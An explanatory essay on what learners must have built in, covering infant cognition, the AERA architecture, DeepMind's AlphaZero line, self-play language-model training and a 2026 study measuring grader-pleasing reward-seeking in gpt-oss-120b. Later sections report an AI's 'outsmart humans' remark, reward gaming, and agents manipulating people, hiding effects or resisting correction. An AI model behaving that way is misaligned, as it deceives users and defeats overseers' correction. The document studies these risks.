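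Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, objected to views like Turner's because people's values are partly heritable. Heritability is good evidence that genes influence values, but it does not show that genes encode the values themselves. Genes could make one person more religious than another by changing the strength of a social drive, without containing any information about religion. Drives can also change without learning, as the sex drive does at puberty.

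### What infants know about objects

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks children start with considerably more than a good learning algorithm. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues that they have six systems of *core knowledge*, which concern objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social beings. Each system is specific to its subject and appears early in life. On this view, infants can learn quickly because they already divide the world into the right kinds of things.

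Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at events. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers placed a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped where the box would block it. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the hidden box was still there and expected it to stop the screen.

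Susan Rivera and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 1999. They skipped the repeated swings at the start, and infants still looked longer at the full swing. But infants did so just as strongly when there was no box to block the screen, so they may have preferred to watch more movement. In Baillargeon's earlier version without a box, infants who had seen the repeated swings looked about equally at both movements. This suggests that a preference for movement does not fully explain the original result, but the original experiment is weaker evidence for knowledge of objects than it first appeared.

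Five-month-olds have also had five months to learn. The study of chicks that saw only jumping objects, in which Spelke was one of the researchers, is better evidence on this point. It supports an innate expectation about objects in chickens and makes one in humans more plausible, but it does not support all six of Spelke's systems. Some nativists argue for more than six. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, call Spelke's focus on them "too confining".

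### Disagreements about bias and disagreements about goals

Spelke's dispute with empiricists is mainly about inductive bias. Pandey, Wood and Wood point out that the two sides disagree about whether innate priors concern particular subjects, such as objects and number, or apply to experience of any kind. Settling this would not show what an infant wants. Even looking-time experiments depend on infants finding some events more interesting than others, and knowledge of objects does not explain that interest.

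Turner's problem is about goals, specifically what makes death frightening and friends attractive. The problem is easier if Spelke is right that concepts of agents and social beings are present at birth, because drives could connect to those concepts. Byrnes's division of the brain bears on the disagreements about both goals and innate concepts, because in it the cortex has no innate content and reward comes from elsewhere in the brain.

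The chick's response to faces combines recognition with evaluation, but one can vary without the other. Rosa-Salva and colleagues cite earlier work in which newly hatched chicks saw face-like patterns with eye-like concentric circles. Females approached the patterns more strongly, while males tended to avoid them, possibly because the circles triggered a defence against predators.

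## AERA: a program grown from a small seed of knowledge and goals

Biologists have to infer what a chick has built in from how it behaves, but the designers of a computer program can list what they put into it. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) described AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a program that starts with a small amount of hand-written material, called a *seed*, and builds the rest of its knowledge from experience. They hoped that such programs would eventually run robots, cars and power grids for long periods without help from engineers.

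Nivel and colleagues state that nobody can build a system "completely from scratch", and that a system cannot build itself that way. It needs some "innate" knowledge before it can interact with the world. They also assume that the world is not random and stays stable long enough for the program to see the same kinds of events recur, which is a modest version of Hume's principle that nature is uniform.

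### What the seed contained

The researchers used AERA to build an agent called S1, which had to learn how to conduct an interview by watching two people do it. S1 could control the arms and voice of a figure in a virtual room. Its seed contained:

- commands such as "move hand", "grab", "release" and "point at"
- categories for what it would sense, such as an object's type and colour, speech, and each person's role
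- a few models of what the commands do, for example that grabbing an object links it to the hand
- a few top-level goals, which the designers call drives

A drive usually describes something the program cannot observe. For example, S1 receives no direct signal that an interviewer is pleased. The designers therefore wrote *top-level models*, which specify the observable events that count as success. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues give two of these definitions in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*. S1 counted as having pleased the interviewer if the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question, and as having got the interviewee to speak if the interviewee produced speech.

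Besides the seed, AERA has a built-in program called the executive, which runs the models, decides what to work on next and creates new models. Learning never changes the executive, so AERA differs from a "seed AI", a program that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Learning from surprises

Most of what AERA learns consists of small causal models, each linking a cause to an effect. When the program observes the cause, it predicts the effect. When the effect is a goal, it makes the cause a subgoal. Suppose S1 is the interviewee and has learned that putting a cube where the interviewer points leads to a "thank you". Working backwards from the "thank you", it sets the subgoal of having the cube in that place, then holding the cube, then grabbing it. "Grab" is a command it can carry out.

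The program looks for new models when a prediction fails, or when it reaches a goal without predicting that it would. After an unexpected success, the executive goes through its record of recent events, removes those that existing models have already used, and treats each of the rest as a possible cause, using the rule of thumb that "time precedence indicates causality". After a failed prediction, it looks in the same way for a condition that might explain the failure. The resulting model blocks the old one whenever that condition recurs.

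Many of these guesses will be wrong, so the executive tracks each model's reliability, which is the number of correct predictions it has made divided by one more than its total number of predictions. Suppose S1 hears "thank you" just after the interviewee has glanced at the table and put down a cube. It creates one model for the glance and one for the cube, each with a reliability of 1/2 after this first success. If, after ten predictions each, the cube model has been right nine times and the glance model twice, their reliabilities are 9/11, about 0.82, and 2/11, about 0.18. The executive stops acting on a model whose reliability falls below one threshold, and deletes it if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

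Nivel and colleagues illustrate generalisation with buses. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates both go to Reykjavik University. The program keeps what they have in common and replaces the rest with a variable, which gives the rule that any yellow 19 goes there. Yellow buses numbered 14 and 15 do not, so by the same method it concludes that yellow buses don't go there, with an exception for the 19s. For a time it also keeps narrower rules about individual buses, and discards them if they prove less useful. A rule based on licence plates would fit all four buses just as well, so the preference for the number comes from the program, not the data. For the same reason, the program would keep "yellow" in the rule until it saw a number 19 of another colour, even if colour has nothing to do with the route.

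Goals affect what AERA predicts as well as what it does. AERA never has time to make every possible inference, so its executive ranks them, and a prediction ranks higher if its model also serves a valuable current goal. Without drives, AERA would have no goals, so by the published formulas no prediction would have any priority and the program would not predict at all. Solomonoff induction can predict without preferring any outcome because it has unlimited computing time.

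### Two interviews

In the experiments, two people at separate screens saw each other as figures at a table in a virtual room. Sensors tracked their head and arm movements, and commercial software turned their speech into words. S1 received all this as data until it could accurately predict the main types of event. It then replaced one of the people, in either role.

| | Moving blocks | Talking about recycling |
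|---|---|---|
| The interviewer's task | Get the interviewee to move cubes and spheres | Ask about the materials of six objects, such as a can and a newspaper |
| The interviewee's task | Move them, without speaking | Answer, with gestures |
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| S1's recorded performance | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
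| Reported errors | 0 | 0 |

In the block experiment, S1 learned that it had to grab an object before moving it, and that as interviewer it could ask the other person to move the object instead. S1 also learned to point when saying "there", and to use "it" for an object already under discussion by linking the word to the object involved in its most valuable current goals. The researchers attribute the much longer training in the recycling experiment to the complexity of the sentences.

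One test put S1 in a situation it had not observed. S1 had seen the interviewer interrupt towards the end of an interview that was about to run over its time limit. In the test, S1 was the interviewer, and the person deliberately gave long answers to the first questions. S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun. This suggests that S1 had connected interrupting with the goal of keeping to the time limit, not just with the closing minutes of an interview.

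The absence of errors is weaker evidence of S1's ability than it seems. The researchers looked for errors by watching the recordings. They also ran a statistical analysis, which found that events such as questions, answers and head movements followed one another in similar patterns whether or not S1 took part. This analysis cannot show whether an answer made sense. The recordings were also short. At the pace of the interviews it had observed, S1 would take about 50 turns in 15 minutes. A speaker who got one turn in twenty wrong on average would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of making no mistakes in that time.

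### How small was the seed?

S1 received no grammar or word list. But the speech recogniser made so many mistakes that the researchers let it pass only the 100 permitted words to S1. The seed's definition of a pleased interviewer also already included the phrase "thank you".

S1 also did not have to discover that the world contains objects, because its input gave the type and colour of every cube and a label for every tracked body part. Even chicks, which seem to hatch expecting hidden objects to persist, have to pick those objects out of an image. AERA's designers argue that specialised devices are more efficient than general learning for well-defined jobs such as speech recognition. Using them is sensible engineering, but it moves much of the difficulty from the learner to the interface.

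S1 watched two of its own developers, who improvised but tried not to make mistakes. Their questions and answers were always correct and consistent. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect language would have pushed the observation time well above 20 hours. S1 then performed with the same two people. The researchers expected its skills to work with others, because the participants were not trained actors and followed no script, but they did not demonstrate this.

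| Built-in part | S1 |
|---|---|
| Interface | Receives labelled body positions, objects with a type and colour, and recognised words with their timing and pitch; controls its arms and speech |
| Learning rule | After a surprise, create candidate causal models, then keep those that predict well |
| Inductive bias | Earlier events may cause later ones; numerical relations are linear; features that stay the same across cases matter more than those that vary; the seed's models of its own commands |
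| Standard of evaluation | The drives, with hand-written definitions of success |

The seed contained little about conversation, and S1 learned word order, turn-taking and the use of pronouns from observation. But the designers tailored S1's goals to the task. For the recycling experiment, they added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. Neither paper reports a run with part of the seed missing, so the experiments do not establish which parts S1 needed.

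### Goals the program may not rewrite

AERA programs constantly add and delete models, but the designers barred them from rewriting the part that manages their motivations, because a program with this power might break the constraints they had imposed on it. They call this *bounded* autonomy, meaning that the program decides how to carry out its mission but not what the mission is.

The way AERA learns is another reason not to let it change its own goals. The program can safely try out a bad model, because the model will make wrong predictions and the executive will delete it. Wrong predictions would not expose a bad goal in the same way. If S1 changed its goal from hearing "thank you" to saying it, it could achieve the goal at any time, and no failed prediction would reveal a problem.

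Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of AERA's designers, had earlier proposed another way to protect a goal. His *Gödel machine* may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement by the standard it started with. The proof must also cover the effects of all later rewrites. Nivel and colleagues consider this extremely hard, and nobody had built such a machine when they wrote.

Designers who ban a system from rewriting its goals assume they got those goals right the first time. The ban protects their definition of success as well as the drive itself. For example, S1 counts an interviewer as pleased even if they say "thank you" only to end a tedious interview, and it has no other evidence from which to learn otherwise.

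A goal can also lose influence while its content stays the same, and the ban does not prevent this. An overloaded AERA program can lower the priority of some of its drives, which can delay or cancel the subgoals that come from them, although S1 did not use this option. A drive can also be a constraint. When two goals conflict, the program compares their expected values, which depend on how urgent each goal is and how likely it is to be achieved. A constraint could therefore remain unaltered and still lose to a more urgent goal. Designers who wanted an absolute limit would have to protect the ranking of the goals too.

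### Starting from what the learner can observe

Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, hypothesised that a properly built program could learn about any phenomenon if the program's seed refers to variables it can observe at "birth" and if anything new shares at least one observable or inferred feature with what the program already knows.

If S1's seed had defined a pleased interviewer as one who smiles, S1 could never have recognised success, because it received head and arm movements but no facial expressions. Using "thank you" as the sign instead avoids this problem because the speech recogniser can supply those words from the start. Turner raised a similar difficulty about genes and learned concepts.

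New knowledge must overlap with what the program already knows, so that it can build on it. S1 could learn that asking someone to move a cube gets it moved because it already had a model of how its own hand changes position. But the no-free-lunch theorems still apply, so the program has to assume that shared features are a useful guide.

S1 could learn only from surprises in what it happened to observe, so it had difficulty finding hidden causes, and it did not design experiments to look for them. The researchers had tried "motor babbling", in which a program makes exploratory movements, but this required additional goals that they had to write by hand and insert at chosen moments. They left motor babbling out of S1.

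The AERA project's website also calls the system the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture and describes it as under development. Later work listed in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* includes a 2024 doctoral thesis on causal generalisation and a paper on planning that won a best-paper award that year. The list also includes Thórisson (2021), which argued for the hypothesis that a general learner has to generate explanations, and so must represent causes explicitly and inspect its own knowledge. This would add to what such a learner must have built in. Language models now converse about far more than recycling, although their designers did not give them explicit causal models. This makes it doubtful that conversation requires such models, but language models also learn from vastly more language than S1 received in 20 hours.

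## AlphaZero and other programs trained without human examples

AERA's designers did not report running S1 with part of its seed missing. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, did something similar with programs that play board games. Between 2016 and 2019 it published a series of programs, each with less built-in knowledge of its game than the one before, and each played as well as or better than its predecessor.

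The series began with Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. The original program, AlphaGo, learned from expert human games and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### Removing the human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. The network's weights are random at first, so the program's early play is random too.

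To choose a move, the program runs a *tree search*, which explores possible moves and replies in 1,600 simulations. The search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that have had few visits. The program then picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the network's value closer to the result of the game, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For example, if the value was 0.2 and the player won, the squared error is 0.64. The improved network makes the next search better.

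After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers had also redesigned the network, so this result does not isolate the effect of removing human games. They found that two of the design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started by learning from human games and used handcrafted features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for Master, and won their match 89 games to 11. Master used several kinds of human knowledge, so the match doesn't show which of them made it weaker.

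A network trained only to imitate human experts was stronger at first and remained better at predicting their moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. This may be because its network was built to relate neighbouring points.

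Removing the search hurt performance far more than removing the human games. When the trained network played its most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with search.

### Removing the symmetries and the rules

AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go built in. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game, and its designers used this to turn each training position into eight. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which did not use this method or most of the tuning for individual games. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

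AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but it had trained on 21 million games of Go and its opponent on 4.9 million, so the extra data may have made up for the missing symmetries. In chess, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion program with handcrafted rules for evaluating positions. Chess suits this kind of network less well than Go because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move.

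AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), uses a learned model for all three instead. The model turns the position into a set of numbers and predicts how a move would change them. These numbers don't have to describe a real board, as long as they help predict good moves, rewards and the eventual result. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best method in 42 of them.

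| Program | What DeepMind removed | What remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and handcrafted features | Rules, symmetries, board grid, tree search, win or loss | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries and most tuning for each game | Rules, board grid, tree search, win, draw or loss | Beat three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, board grid, tree search, win, draw or loss | Matched AlphaZero |

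Even MuZero relied on the rules in some ways. It received a list of the legal moves in the actual position, and other software enforced the rules and reported the result. Its designers also gave the chess network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws, a choice based on their knowledge of how chess games are drawn.

DeepMind kept the signal for winning and losing, which the rules for moving the pieces could not have replaced. The same rules would work for a game in which the checkmated player wins. The designers also had to choose the value of a draw. AlphaZero scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, so it should prefer a 55 per cent chance of winning and a 45 per cent chance of losing, which is worth 0.1 on average, to a certain draw. If the designers had set a draw at 0.2, it should prefer the draw.

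### Was the slate blank?

DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards superhuman performance "with no human input", and the research paper described its training as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that the programs had tree search, the layout of the board and the rules built in. They also had built-in convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. People have to learn the rules of Go, so in this respect the programs started with more than a person does.

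Marcus thought DeepMind's earlier Atari program was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, because it had no built-in game rules or tree search. He assumed that it could not have learned to play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero did, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra innate structure. He also expected that a program able to play both Go and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than either program had.

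One reply is that the game-specific parts could be removed and the rest are general. AlphaZero had already stopped using board symmetries, and MuZero later removed the rules from its search and still learned both kinds of game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong.

MuZero also provides some evidence for Marcus's side. When its designers replaced its search-based training with Q-learning in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Tree search was useful even in a type of game where Marcus expected it to have little value. MuZero needed machinery that the Atari program lacked, but the additions contained no knowledge of any particular game.

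"Tabula rasa" accurately describes the network's starting weights and its lack of human games, but not the program as a whole. The researchers listed most of the program's built-in knowledge themselves, so the dispute is mostly about what the phrase suggests. Marcus's more important point is that success in board games doesn't show how much built-in knowledge other problems require. At a 2017 debate, he proposed ten things that AI might need built in, including representations of objects and causality. The deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate.

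Richard Sutton also used chess and Go as examples in *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay against building in human knowledge. He argued that such knowledge helped at first, but that general methods able to use growing amounts of computing power, specifically search and learning, eventually worked better.

Sutton's argument concerns only one of the four built-in parts, inductive bias. He still wants researchers to build in good general methods, including a learning rule. His argument doesn't address the standard of evaluation, because extra computing power makes a program better at whatever earns the reward. AlphaGo Zero's win over Master supports his argument, although AlphaGo Zero first played 29 million games against itself, far more than any person could play.

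### A language model that sets its own problems

A game comes with rules and a way to decide the winner, but developers who train language models to reason usually have to collect thousands of problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a system without such a collection. The system, called the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a single language model that invents coding problems and then tries to solve them.

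Suppose the model writes a program that adds up a list of numbers, and chooses the input 2, 3. The system runs the program in Python, a programming language, and gets 5. It discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. It can then set three kinds of problem:

- *Deduction*: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output 5, find an input that produces it. Both 2, 3 and 1, 4 are correct.
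- *Induction*: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The description is there because many programs fit any set of examples, as with the thermostat's log.

Python checks each answer, and a correct one earns a reward of 1. The reward for inventing a problem depends on how often the model solves it. If it succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is 0, because the model would learn nothing from the problem. The formula gives the highest rewards to problems the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Wrong answers and badly formatted ones are penalised. Training then makes the model more likely to produce highly rewarded problems and answers, and the loop repeats.

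The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. On tests written by people, its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although it had practised only on coding problems it had written itself. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, though some models trained on mathematics problems still did better in mathematics. Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

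The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using a version that started from the general model Qwen2.5-7B. With all parts in place, training raised its average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained the model only to solve problems and not to invent better ones, it still reached 45.4, so most of the gain did not depend on learning which problems to set.

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The system started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, used Python to check correctness, and used a fixed formula to determine which problems were worth setting. The researchers chose the three kinds of problem and wrote the instructions for inventing them. The system could start without an example program only because the pretrained model could already write one.

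Python checks only the answer, not the reasoning that leads to it. A version based on another model, Llama 3.1, once wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said such systems still need oversight.

### Successors in 2026

Researchers have since tried to remove or replace each of these supports. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several related systems. One of them, Agent0, can use tools and takes the majority answer among its own attempts as correct. This method needs no outside judge, but it can reward a mistake the model makes consistently. Another, SPICE, takes both questions and reference answers from documents. *SPADE* (2026) extends self-play to executable environments that adapt to the learner.

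*G-Zero* (2026) goes further by removing the outside check, so that a model can practise tasks with no single right answer. Its reward comes from an internal signal that reflects how difficult a question is and how informative a hint about it is. The paper describes this as independence from "human ground truth". But people still chose the signal, and without an outside check a model could score higher on it without giving better answers.

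*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, doing without even a pretrained model. It starts with two networks whose weights are random. The *generator* writes programs in a tiny language that can express any computation, and the *learner* tries to predict each byte of their output. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs whose output would change the learner's weights in much the same direction as its recent learning had. Output that the learner has mastered would barely change the weights, and noise would change them in unrelated directions. The researchers had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by adding random bytes.

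Although neither network trained on natural data, the learner became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music with more computing power. It could also work out new tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples alone. The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas sampling programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. That random sampling resembles Solomonoff's prior, and learners trained on it improved much more slowly.

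In models with fewer than 25 million parameters, a hand-designed grammar that built in human knowledge still gave better training data than self-play for predicting text and code, the areas it was designed for. Self-play did better on images, music and speech. Cowsik and colleagues used some natural text and DNA to choose training settings, and they acknowledge that no amount of self-play can teach a model facts about a particular world. A model can learn from self-play that sequences often repeat, but not what the capital of France is.

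| Built-in part | AlphaZero | Absolute Zero Reasoner | Cowsik and colleagues' networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Receives the board as a grid and chooses a legal move | Reads and writes text, and Python runs its programs | The learner reads bytes and predicts the next; the generator writes programs |
| Learning rule | Move the network towards the search's choices and the game's result | Make well-rewarded problems and answers more likely | Reduce the learner's prediction error; make well-rewarded programs more likely |
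| Inductive bias | Convolutional layers, and a search that uses the rules | Everything the pretrained model learned from human text and code | The design of the networks, and a preference for short programs |
| Standard of evaluation | Win, draw or loss | Correctness according to Python, and a formula for useful problems | Prediction error, and a formula for useful programs |

### Is reward enough?

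In 2021 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, wrote *Reward is enough* with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, without a separate goal for each. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from taking them.

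The proposal is consistent with the claim that a learner needs a standard of evaluation, because it assumes one. Under the proposal, a single simple standard could lead to everything else. But Singh's own earlier experiments with hungry and thirsty agents suggest that a reward that matches the goal exactly may not be enough for a limited learner.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the assumption that one number per step can represent everything an agent should care about. Silver and his co-authors had suggested that the number could be a weighted combination of objectives. But suppose an agent can get 10 units of safety and no speed, 10 of speed and no safety, or 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced option scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no weighting makes the balanced option best. Scoring each option by its lower quantity would favour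 balance, and that score is also a single number, so the example counts only against weighted sums.

*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that maximising reward does not explain knowledge, language or imitation, and compares the claim that it does to radical behaviourism and to economists' picture of people as pure maximisers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal a "dogma". It recommends treating this dogma with nuance and dropping the other two entirely.

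The critics are right that a reward does not explain how an agent acquires an ability. An agent rewarded for food still needs an inductive bias to generalise from one nut to the next. *Reward is enough* is more plausible as a claim about why abilities are useful than about how to build them.

### Rewards from the world

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that AI trained on human data and human ratings cannot go far beyond what people already know, because a rater who judges a plan in advance may reject a better idea. They proposed *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of actions in the world. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, and a science assistant's on measurements of a new material. The user would set the goal, and a neural network would learn how to combine the measurements into a reward.

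Measuring a heart rate does not establish that 60 is better than 90, so in this proposal the user still supplies the standard. Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the brain relies on innate drives, replied in 2025 that the essay leaves a serious alignment problem unsolved. An agent rewarded for signs that people are satisfied might learn to manipulate or coerce them into showing those signs. Silver and Sutton suggested that people could gradually correct a bad reward when they noticed its effects. That would work only if the agent had not learned to hide those effects or resist correction.

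David Silver and Richard Sutton are now building companies around learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026, and its cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, one of the DiscoRL researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will use Google's data centres. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton wants to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

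In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world. Cowsik and colleagues instead present synthetic data as a way to extend the argument of Sutton's essay. Self-play worked in Go partly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Nobody has a perfect simulator of a patient's health, so a health assistant would have to learn from real patients, where mistakes are more serious than losing a game.

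## Language models: goals learned from text and from graded training

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from the consequences of its own actions, but language models begin by learning from human text. At that stage they are not rewarded for achieving anything. Yet the finished models carry out long tasks and try another approach when one fails. They copy much of their purposeful behaviour from human text, which makes them the hardest case for the view that designers have to build in a learner's goals as a reward signal.

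### Predicting the next token

A *token* is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a network reads an enormous amount of text and at each point gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its predictions are scored by log loss, as in the theorems about Solomonoff induction. If the network gives "window" a higher probability than "door" after "Ana was cold, so she shut the", its loss is lower when the next token is "window" than when it is "door". Training adjusts the network's connections to make the token that did come next more probable.

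Human text often describes people pursuing goals, so a network predicts it better if it tracks what people want and how they usually get it. To generate text, software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Other software can execute some of this output as commands. A model connected to a house in this way might shut a real window, because a text about a cold room would probably continue with someone shutting the window.

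A model trained to predict need not have prediction as its own goal. Suppose the training text consists entirely of records of fair coin tosses. The trained model gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so its loss is 1 bit per toss, and when it generates a record it produces a mixture of the two. An agent that wanted to keep its loss low would write heads every time, because it could then predict each toss with certainty. Pretraining does not push the network toward doing this, because the training text already exists and the model's predictions cannot change it.

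### Sutton's objection

Sutton's case against language models also starts from the fact that predicting tokens does not influence them. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the models do have a goal, next-token prediction. Sutton answered that this is not a "substantive goal" because of that lack of influence.

Sutton thinks that intelligence requires goals, and cites McCarthy's definition of it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Without a goal, no action is better than another. A reinforcement learner can judge whether an action was right by the reward that followed, but a language model in a conversation gets no such signal about what it says. Patel proposed that imitation at least gives the model a good prior from which to learn by experience. Sutton rejected this too. He argued that prior knowledge is an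 initial guess at the truth, and that in this setting nothing counts as the truth.

Sutton allowed an exception for mathematics, where he said models can have the goal of finding a proof and are in some way given it. The exception is large, because if people can give a model that goal, they can also give it the goal of making a program pass its tests. Sutton also called the reward function "arbitrary". In chess the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it might be nuts. So in his own framework, too, the goal comes from outside the learner.

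In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. This is mathematically correct, because if a model gives the right token a probability of *p*, the update that reduces its log loss is the same, on average, as the update from a one-token episode with a reward of 1/*p* for producing that token. But an episode that ends after one token cannot reward a model for working towards a later result, so the comparison does not address Sutton's complaint that prediction has no consequences.

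A better answer is to read McCarthy's definition broadly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that the goals need not be the agent's own, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton has since estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Goals from instructions and from imitation

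Some philosophers think agency requires more than the ability to achieve goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on what the individual system has learned and done, the ways it can respond, and its surroundings. A Mars rover doesn't meet this definition because people prescribe what it does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time didn't meet it either, but thought that combining two existing designs for more elaborate agents might produce one that did. Their definition concerns whether a system's goals are its own. To check the separate question of whether its behaviour is directed at an outcome, one can do as Ashby did and change the circumstances to see whether the system still reaches that outcome.

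*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allows such a check on goals that a model learned by imitation. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, put OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b in a workspace with documents recording the conflicting preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership and the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training. They instructed the model to side with one party, kept the runs in which it did so, and deleted the instruction. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared as an aim of its own. For each party, they trained a separate copy of the model to imitate the results, using no reward signal.

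They then changed what each copy believed by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version, the grader prefers *comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer loops. The other version reverses these preferences. The documents have to give the two parties opposite preferences because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In an early trial, a copy trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions.

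On short programming problems with no instruction about whom to please, the copy trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader preferred them and the users did not. All three copies favoured their own party on these problems. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers think this is partly because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they began.

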